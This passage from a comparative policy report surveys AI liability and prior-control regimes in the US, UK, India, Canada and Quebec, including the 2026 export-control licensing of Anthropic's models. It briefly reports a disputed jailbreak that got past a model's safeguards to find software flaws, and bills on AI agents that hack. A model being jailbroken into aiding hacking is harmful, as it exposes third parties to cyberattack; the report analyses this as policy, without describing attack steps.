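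Hawley's 2026 proposal concerns hacking by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Hawley announced the bill on 29 September and had introduced it with the Democrat Chris Murphy by 1 October, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

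Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness. A hacked company would have to show that the developer consciously ignored a serious risk, or something close to it. The bill could still help businesses with purely financial losses, since American courts often reject negligence claims for those. At a Senate hearing, Hawley described the principle more broadly as "if you break it, you pay for it". That would be strict liability, which his bill does not appear to provide.

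Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability for developers at the same hearing. He praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable enough" to handle new problems but still wanted Congress to act. He also warned that criminal laws may be hard to use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill mainly about government oversight of frontier models, would likewise make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

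Some states have already passed laws on liability for AI harm. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still use other defences, such as arguing that the harm was not foreseeable. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and lets people sue if a breach of the law injures them.

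Other proposals would protect developers. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their model. Developers could have chosen this outside assessment, step 4 on the prior-control scale, in return for less exposure to lawsuits. The legal-family prediction assumes this trade-off, but SB 813 offered it within a single common-law state.

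### Choice or default

Existing injury law applied to AI automatically in the United States because no legislature had replaced it, so Americans did not need to choose lawsuits as the remedy for AI harm. Civil-law countries have a similar default. The French Civil Code, for example, makes people pay for damage they cause through their own fault, and that rule can cover a careless AI developer.

The United States stands out more for its number of suits, but its common-law tradition is only one possible reason. American lawyers often work for a share of the award, each side can demand many of the other's documents, and juries can award punitive damages on top of compensation. Several of these features are rare in other common-law countries.

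*How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* finds that California and New York account for most of the major AI suits in its sample, and attributes California's share to the technology and entertainment firms there. The woman with epilepsy was a Chinese national, and her parents sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

The debate in Washington also suggests that the United States relies on liability by default. President Trump and most of the Republicans at the September hearing resisted new regulation mainly because they feared falling behind China, not because they thought courts would handle AI harm better. The day before the hearing, Trump had announced safety commitments by AI executives that he called "morally binding". These commitments are at step 0 on the prior-control scale.

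People who want stronger liability often also want controls that apply before harm occurs. Hawley, for example, is also sponsoring a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to create a federal programme for testing advanced AI. State legislatures have chosen lawsuits more deliberately, as California did with AB 316, though the state's SB 243 combines a right to sue with a duty that applies before anyone is hurt.

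Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were considering a statutory "duty of care" for AI developers. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove, before any harm occurred, that it was taking reasonable care. Courts already apply this standard in negligence cases, but a judge or jury does so after an accident.

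## Government permission for frontier models in the United States

While the first ChatGPT lawsuits waited for trial, the federal government briefly decided who could use the most capable American AI models. In June 2026, without a new act of Congress, it required one developer to get a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, and it asked another developer to hold back a release.

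### The events of June 2026

In April, the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of AI systems' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".

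Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. Taking part is voluntary, and under section 3(c) officials may not treat this part of the order as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

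Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The company now needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version it sold to the public, and risked civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

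Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen the technique expose only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, reports the government's version. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a much more serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

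Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The June order encourages this kind of voluntary cooperation, but it did not protect the company.

On 26 June, Lutnick let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable became publicly available again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

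OpenAI had planned to open its new GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but on 26 June it launched them for a small group of partners only. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for this and that the company had told officials who the partners were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes a larger government role, with officials approving each customer and a limit of about 20 partners at launch. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". According to Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, the public got the models on 9 July, a day after news reports that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

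### How an export control became a licence

Export controls normally govern what leaves a country, such as missile parts or advanced chips. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for goods, software and "technology" that have both civilian and military uses. Two features of the system let Lutnick affect users in the United States.

One is the *deemed export*. If an American firm shows controlled blueprints to a Brazilian engineer visiting Texas, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The other is the *is-informed letter*, in which the department tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had often used such letters to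 stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never used one so broadly.

On paper, then, Anthropic needed permission to serve foreigners. In practice, because it couldn't tell who they were, it needed permission to serve anybody.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. A section of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under the Act allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

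### What a developer can contest

A developer could object first that using a model is not an export. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it work. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of technology. The department itself advised companies, in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

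The department could answer that access may gradually give the technology away through *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. But the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review infers that a laborious route to the technology is not enough for a deemed export.

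Rozenshtein suggests a different argument for the government, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. He thought the legal case was at least plausible on its face, but he wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter names the two models but doesn't specify any kind of answer, so it doesn't fit his argument well.

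The order's breadth is another weak point. The military-intelligence rule covers a list of countries, but Lutnick's licence requirement also applied to Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that rule against every foreign person.

Licensing also faces a free-speech objection. Export rules exempt software that its maker has already published widely, partly to protect the free flow of information. Whether a model or its output is speech remains unsettled, as Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia* showed. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections even while that question is open.

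The department's factual claims are harder to contest than its legal authority. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, so it had little to rebut. The 2018 Act also exempts the department's decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Companies are left mainly with claims that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

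Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued that the department had no authority to issue the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left the company with much less to ask a court for.

### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though he concedes that no single step does. He says they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may use it. A developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic has good reason to treat the next government request as an order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation,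 on the political right, likewise described a "de facto involuntary" system of approval.

The White House denies that it is overseeing AI models. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, it said that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. The law partly supports this denial, because the president could not have created a mandatory permit system through the executive order without a statute authorizing it, as Just Security points out.

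The timing also counts against calling it licensing. A drug company knows what evidence it must present and waits for approval before selling a drug. Anthropic had already released Fable when the letter arrived, and there had been no public standard to meet beforehand. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the episode "arbitrary" and "post-hoc" for this reason. The episode resembles a product recall, except that a recalled product does not usually need a licence to return.

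The models score differently on the prior-control scale. The June order is at step 0 because participation is voluntary. Fable and Mythos were at step 5 between 12 and 30 June, when it was unlawful to supply them to a foreign national without the department's consent. GPT-5.6 is harder to score because OpenAI had no published legal duty to wait, which makes the formal score 0, but the company acted for two weeks as though step 5 applied.

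Later developments are difficult to score because the government has not released the rules. It finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Coleman reports that the framework leaves out models that anyone can download and encourages companies to share their most capable closed models. On 13 October, Conner (2026) still listed which models the framework covers and who may see it as unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*. In early November, the White House's cyber office declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

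A secret framework could put strong pressure on companies or almost none. Without evidence of a penalty for refusing, step 0 is the right formal score, though it probably understates the government's influence over the three or four companies concerned.

### State laws that require publication

California and New York have passed binding laws on frontier models, and neither requires approval.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model they release, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must regularly send the state's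 emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

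Both laws fit step 2, because a large developer must disclose certain information to the public and the state but doesn't have to wait for consent. They come near step 3, since a developer must also carry out the assessments it has promised. But the developer writes the framework itself, and neither law sets a level of safety the model must reach. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk go somewhat further, because they require developers to reduce the risks they find.

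| Models | What the developer must do | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Covered frontier models under the June order | Nothing, but it may offer early access | 0 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June 2026 | Get a federal licence before serving any foreign national | 5 |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July 2026 | Nothing in published law, but OpenAI waited at the government's request | 0, or 5 in practice |
| Large developers' models under SB 53 | Publish a framework and a report, and inform the state | 2 |
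| Large developers' models under the RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same | 2 |

AI companies have lobbied for federal law to override state AI laws, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a version OpenAI proposed in 2026, in which Congress would copy SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois measure, SB 315, into federal law and then stop states from adding their own rules. Earlier, in July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), whose survey runs to mid-August 2026, describes state law as the source of many of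 the country's binding rules on AI.

### Three proposals in Congress

Anthropic does not oppose a government power to stop dangerous releases. Days before Lutnick's letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, provided that outside experts assessed the model and the law guarded against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

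By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand before release:

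- The **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

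A power to block a model is weaker than a rule requiring approval, because the developer can go ahead if the regulator does nothing. Under an approval rule, the developer has to wait. Only the MONITOR Act would clearly put frontier models at step 5. Unlike the June letter, it would do so permanently and in public.

The SAFE AI Act would increase both prior control and liability, as the EU chose to do in 2024. This combination fits the legal-family prediction poorly.

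Other bills would not require government approval. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require security testing and independent audits. If the audits had to come before release, the bill would be at step 4.

### An emergency measure or a lasting change

Legal family can't account for the sharp changes in American policy on frontier models since 2023. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to notify the government about their most powerful models and share safety test results, which was step 2. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, leaving federal policy at step 0. Seventeen months later, his administration required a licence.

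A defender of legal origins theory could reasonably reply that the theory allows for state control in emergencies, so the June episode may show little about how the country normally regulates. The episode resembled an emergency in several ways. It lasted 18 days and applied to one company, and on the day it ended the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes the episode to the lack of a standard process for judging a model's risks, which left officials with only blunt tools.

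But Lutnick was applying a permanent licensing system to a new product. The United States has licensed exports in peacetime since the 1940s, and the 2018 Act, unlike the law behind most economic sanctions, does not require the president to declare an emergency first. The effects of the controls also outlasted the 18 days. Anthropic's commitments cover future models, and officials finished their framework a month after the controls ended.

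The episode may instead have been more about Anthropic than about AI. The Pentagon had been in dispute with the company since early 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as vindication. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. If hostility to one firm explains the letter, the letter is poor evidence of how any legal system approaches risk. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 make hostility less convincing as a full explanation, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and still had to wait.

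The intervention was closer to the state-directed style that La Porta and colleagues associate with civil law, though it had fewer published rules than the EU's AI Act. It resembles common law in that the government acted case by case and without a code, and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes "a shadow AI policy" built from such interventions. But common-law judges hear both sides and publish reasons that bind later courts. Lutnick acted by confidential letter, gave no reasons that Anthropic could test, and left nothing for the next developer to rely on.

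The United States, a common-law country, briefly imposed a stricter control on frontier models than the mostly civil-law EU, which leaves developers to assess their own. The practical difference is smaller than the gap between their scores of 5 and 3, because the European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model after release. The gap may also close quickly, since a future president could end the US practice without Congress's approval.

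The type of harm explains more of the American pattern than legal family does. Hacking with a frontier model could hurt very many people at once and cost more than the developer could pay. Shavell expects liability to fail in such cases. The harms in the ChatGPT suits fall on particular people who can identify the company and sue it. In 2026 the same administration demanded a licence because of the hacking risk and left most other harms to the courts.

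## The United Kingdom, India and Canada

The United States has few federal AI rules and many lawsuits, which roughly fits the legal-family prediction for a common-law country. The United Kingdom, India and most of Canada also have few AI rules, but hardly anyone there has won compensation for harm that an AI system caused.

### Britain's existing regulators

The UK has no general AI statute. Since 2023, its governments have left AI to the regulators that already oversee particular fields. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety among these fields.

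If a British employer used the CV-ranking tool from the section on the EU, the data-protection regulator could examine how the employer handled applicants' details, and a rejected applicant could bring a discrimination claim in an employment tribunal. No AI law would require the developer to assess the tool, but the employer would have to assess the privacy risks before using it, a duty Britain kept from EU data-protection law after Brexit. This duty is a form of binding self-assessment (step 3 on the prior-control scale), but it covers risky uses of personal data in general.

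Frontier models are at step 0. The government's AI Security Institute tests many of them, but only by agreement with their developers. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, pointed out that the institute is not a regulator and has no guaranteed access to new models before release. The main exception to Britain's light approach is self-driving cars, which will need government authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

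Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has not introduced them. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 had no AI bill, according to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the existing law as "patchy and confused" and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators.

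Ten days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passed further laws of its own. He hopes to get that agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that there is still no timetable for an AI bill.

A cyber security bill may bring some new powers sooner. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment that would help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In a comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the new clause more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause was still part of a bill in early December, so it gets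 no score.

A week before the amendment, the AI minister told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). That is an argument for prior control, and he didn't suggest that the courts made such control unnecessary.

### Suing over AI in England

If Ana had bought her AI exercise machine in England, she could sue for her injury under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Britain passed this part of the Act to comply with the 1985 European directive, so the rule came from a mostly civil-law bloc.

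Her position would be much weaker if a stand-alone app on her phone had told her to add the 15 kilograms. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out the current law for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that the Ministry of Justice supports. According to A&O Shearman's summary of the statement, *AI liability*, the 1987 Act will generally cover AI only when it is part of a physical product. Without a contract that covers the harm, Ana would have to prove negligence. If nobody was at fault, she would bear the loss herself, because "the risk of harm lies where it falls", as the law firm Freshfields quotes from the statement.

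Negligence is hard to prove against the company that built the underlying model. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that such a developer probably owes no duty of care for uses it could not foresee, and a general-purpose model has a huge range of possible uses. Negligence is easier to prove against the maker of the exercise app. The taskforce adds that an app developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has sent out updates to reduce risks.

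The statement is more optimistic about evidence. If a company failed to keep records that would have explained its system's actions, a court could draw conclusions in the victim's favour. In rare cases where science cannot establish the cause of an injury, English courts have accepted proof that the defendant materially increased the risk of that injury. The taskforce concludes that judges can extend such precedents to AI case by case, much as Yang and Zhang argue common law should develop.

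So far they have had little opportunity. The statement is not binding, and the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that few cases on the subject have reached the courts. No English judgment appears to have awarded damages for an injury caused by an AI system. The best-known British AI judgments dealt with other questions:

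- In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, in a case that was not about compensation.
- In November 2025, the High Court rejected most of Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. That case concerned copyright and trade marks.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, brought a discrimination claim that was closer to an injury case. He had lost access to his account after the app's facial-recognition checks repeatedly failed to match his face. Uber settled the claim in 2024, before judgment.

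One reason for the difference from America may be that English judges, not juries, decide almost all injury claims, and they rarely award punitive damages.

### A British version of the EU's liability law

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, is reviewing the 1987 Act. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. In October 2026 it published proposals for consultation, which the Law Commission's *Product liability* page summarises. The proposals would:

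- count software and AI systems as products, even without a physical device;
- let courts presume a defect in cases with exceptional problems of evidence, unless the defendant disproves it;
- cover the loss or corruption of data, and set new rules for psychiatric harm;
- extend the final deadline for claims to 25 years when an injury takes a long time to appear.

Most of these proposals closely resemble the EU's new Product Liability Directive. If Parliament adopted them, Ana's claim over a phone app would move from the bottom of the liability scale to the top. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year, so any new law is some way off. Until then, people suing over stand-alone software will usually have to prove carelessness in England but not in the EU.

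The committee of MPs listed ten gaps in British law, including both the lack of safety evidence before release and inadequate "liability and redress", and did not treat either as a substitute for the other. The government is also reconsidering liability for insecure software. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that it will consult in 2027 on who should pay for cyber breaches, after years of relying on voluntary codes for software companies.

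### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly told companies to get permission before releasing some AI models, two years before the American export controls on Anthropic. On 1 March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to online platforms. Under the advisory, anyone offering an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model to Indian users needed the government's explicit permission and had to label the model's output as possibly wrong. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done to comply.

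The advisory followed a political row in February, when Google's chatbot Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and the junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the answer broke Indian law. A general election was due to begin in April, and the advisory also told platforms not to let AI threaten the integrity of elections.

The advisory's legal basis was weak. The ministry relied on 2021 rules that require platforms to exercise "due diligence" to keep their immunity from liability for what users post. But neither the rules nor the statute behind them created a licence for AI models, and a ministry can't create one by letter. The advisory also did not specify how much testing was enough, how to apply or how long a decision would take.

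Companies still had some reason to obey. If a platform ignored the ministry, people harmed by content on its service could sue it and argue that it had lost its immunity. Indian officials were therefore using the threat of liability to support a control before release, although it was unclear whether the immunity covered a chatbot's own answers at all.

After criticism from Indian start-ups and foreign investors, Chandrasekhar said on 4 March that the permission requirement applied only to large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the request for labels.

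The first advisory called for government approval (step 5), but its formal score is 0 because it had no clear legal force. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, by contrast, could cite an export-control statute in 2026. Still, both common-law governments quickly sought to require permission, and did so by letter without asking their legislatures, so it is hard to argue that the idea is foreign to common-law officials.

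India then moved towards non-binding guidance. In November 2025, the ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which a committee under the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran had drafted. They set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and advised against a separate AI law for the time being. They recommended setting up a group of officials to coordinate policy, creating a database of AI incidents and expanding the work of India's AI Safety Institute. They also suggested "graded" liability based on a company's role, the level of risk and the care it had taken.

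India then introduced binding rules on synthetic media in February 2026. Services that people use to make realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the results, and platforms must remove some unlawful material within three hours of an official order. The labelling duty is at step 1. India still has no approval process for models, and in August 2026 Prabhakar and colleagues described its AI governance structure as "evolving".

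India has strong liability rules on paper, despite its light regulation of AI. Under the Consumer Protection Act 2019, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, though the Act's definition of a product seems written for physical goods. In the 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster and a gas leak in Delhi, the Supreme Court also created a rule of "absolute" liability for hazardous industries, with fewer defences than the English rule it replaced. No court appears to have applied absolute liability to AI.

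India's courts have a backlog of roughly 50 million cases, so few victims can expect quick compensation. When its main provisions take effect, the country's 2023 data-protection law will weaken liability further by repealing an older right to compensation from companies that carelessly fail to protect sensitive data. The law also creates large fines, which go to the state. For data, at least, India is replacing lawsuits with regulation, the opposite of what its common-law tradition would predict.

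### Canada's abandoned bill

Canada came close to passing a law much like the EU's AI Act. In June 2022, the federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, publish a plain description of each system, and tell the government if a system was likely to cause serious harm. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue.

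The bill would have put high-impact systems at about step 3, with companies checking their own products. It would not have given victims a special right to sue over AI harm.

Critics objected that the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations and that the ministry enforcing it was also responsible for promoting the AI industry. In 2023 the government proposed long amendments, including a list of high-impact uses such as hiring. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. Parliament's session ended the same day, and the bill lapsed.

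Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, took office that May and said he would not revive the bill in its old form. At the start of 2026, Canada had no general federal AI statute. Trudeau's resignation and the new government's priorities explain this better than a common-law preference for courts does, since the previous government had wanted binding duties that applied before release.

Some provinces have gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with 25 or more workers that use AI to screen applicants have had to say so in their public job advertisements. Ontario, a common-law province, is therefore at step 1 for hiring tools.

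The best-known Canadian decision on AI harm concerned Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a discount for bereaved relatives after travelling. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts.

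### Quebec as a test within one country

Canada counts as a common-law country, but Quebec's private law, which covers contracts, property and injuries, is civil law. Britain conquered the French colony and in 1774 let it keep French private law. Quebec can therefore be compared with Canada's common-law provinces, which have the same federal government and currency and many of the same companies.

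British Columbia is a useful common-law comparison for Quebec because both provinces have their own privacy laws for private companies. Quebec tightened its rules through a 2021 reform known as Law 25, most of which had taken effect by September 2023. British Columbia's statute dates from 2003.

| Subject | Quebec | British Columbia's 2003 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made entirely by software | The company must tell the person, explain the main reasons on request and let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision | No specific duty |
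| Impact assessments | Required before a company buys, builds or overhauls a system that handles personal information | No such duty |
| Biometric databases | The company must notify the privacy commission at least 60 days before using one | No such duty |

Quebec's rule on automated decisions is at step 1 of the prior-control scale, its biometric notice is at step 2 and its impact assessment is at step 3. British Columbia is at step 0 on all three, though companies there still need consent for most uses of personal information.

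The grocery chain Metro told Quebec's commission that it planned to use facial recognition against shoplifters, and in early 2025 the commission barred it from starting the system without customers' express consent. In British Columbia, several Canadian Tire stores had scanned customers' faces for years before the privacy commissioner reported in 2023 that they had broken the law. The commissioner also recommended a duty to notify the office about biometric systems, as Quebec requires.

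The Metro decision also shows that the biometric rule can come close to step 5. A company doesn't have to wait for approval after the 60 days, but the commission can block the database.

The civil-law province clearly has more prior control, as the prediction says. But one province cannot show that civil law is the reason, because Quebec differs from British Columbia in several other ways:

- **A European model.** Quebec's legislators drew heavily on the EU's data-protection law.
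- **A scandal.** In 2019, the Quebec financial group Desjardins revealed a data leak that eventually affected about 9.7 million people. The government introduced the reform the following year.
- **Politics.** Quebec has long favoured a more active provincial government, partly to protect its language and autonomy. It regulated privacy in private companies a decade before British Columbia did.
- **Public law.** Quebec's civil law governs relations between private parties. The law on government agencies, including the privacy commission, comes mainly from the English tradition.

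Duties to notify a commission are a particular problem for the legal-family explanation because they fall under public law, which in Quebec is not civil law. Officials trained in civil law may still bring its habits to public law, but the comparison can't separate that influence from the influence of politics.

Britain, the original common-law country, also does not fit the legal-family explanation. It requires impact assessments for risky uses of personal data and has safeguards for automated decisions, and it got these rules from the EU. Copying European data-protection law therefore explains why both Quebec and Britain have more prior control than British Columbia, whereas legal family explains only Quebec.

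### Little control and little liability

Quebec makes claims easier to win than British Columbia does, which is the opposite of what would happen if countries relied on lawsuits wherever they had few rules before release. In British Columbia, someone injured by a defective product generally has to prove that the manufacturer was careless, unless they have a contract claim against the seller. Under Quebec's Civil Code, the victim must prove a safety defect but not carelessness, and the manufacturer must then establish a defence. Quebec's Law 25 also provides for punitive damages of at least C$1,000 when a company harms someone by breaking the privacy rules deliberately or through gross fault. Quebec was the first province to introduce class actions, in 1978, and its courts allow them more readily than most.

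| Jurisdiction | Frontier models | Other duties before or during use | What someone injured by AI must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0 | Impact assessment for risky uses of personal data (3) | Fault for stand-alone software; only a defect for physical products |
| India | 0 | Labels on synthetic media (1) | Only a defect for physical products; unsettled for software |
| British Columbia | 0 | No AI-specific duty in its private-sector privacy law (0) | Usually fault |
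| Quebec | 0 | Automated decisions (1), biometric notice (2), impact assessment (3) | Only a safety defect for physical products; usually fault otherwise |

The scores for frontier models don't differ between civil law and common law, because Quebec, like the other jurisdictions, lets developers decide whether to release them. For stand-alone software, which includes most chatbots, none of the four jurisdictions clearly gives an injured person more than an ordinary fault claim. The EU has stronger rules than these countries on both prior control and liability, and Quebec has stronger rules than British Columbia on both. In these cases the two tend to rise together, perhaps because governments that worry more about harm strengthen both.

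## China, Japan and South Korea

China, Japan and South Korea all built much of their modern private law on German models, but they treat AI very differently. In China, a developer can't release a public chatbot until the internet regulator accepts it. South Korea has companies assess risky systems themselves, and Japan relies mostly on advice.

### A shared German inheritance

Japan based its Civil Code, which took effect in 1898, closely on drafts of Germany's code. Japanese colonial rule brought this law to Korea between 1910 and 1945, and South Korea kept much of it in its Civil Act, which took effect in 1960. China's Nationalist government adopted a German-style code around 1930. The Communists abolished it on the mainland in 1949, but Chinese lawmakers returned to many German concepts when they rebuilt private law after 1978. China's current Civil Code took effect in 2021.

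The legal-origins economists put Japan and South Korea in the German branch. They have classified China less consistently. Their 1998 study of investor protection left it out, and their 2002 survey of business entry counted it as socialist. Their 2008 method for reclassifying socialist countries points to the German branch.

China is a weak test of the legal-family prediction because the result depends on how its legal system is classified. Its approval system supports the prediction if China is a German-law country, but is little evidence about civil law if China is a socialist one. In addition, the AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, a state regulator that is also an office of the Communist Party. Its powers have very little to do with the German law of contracts and injuries, and a one-party state could require permission whatever its private law.

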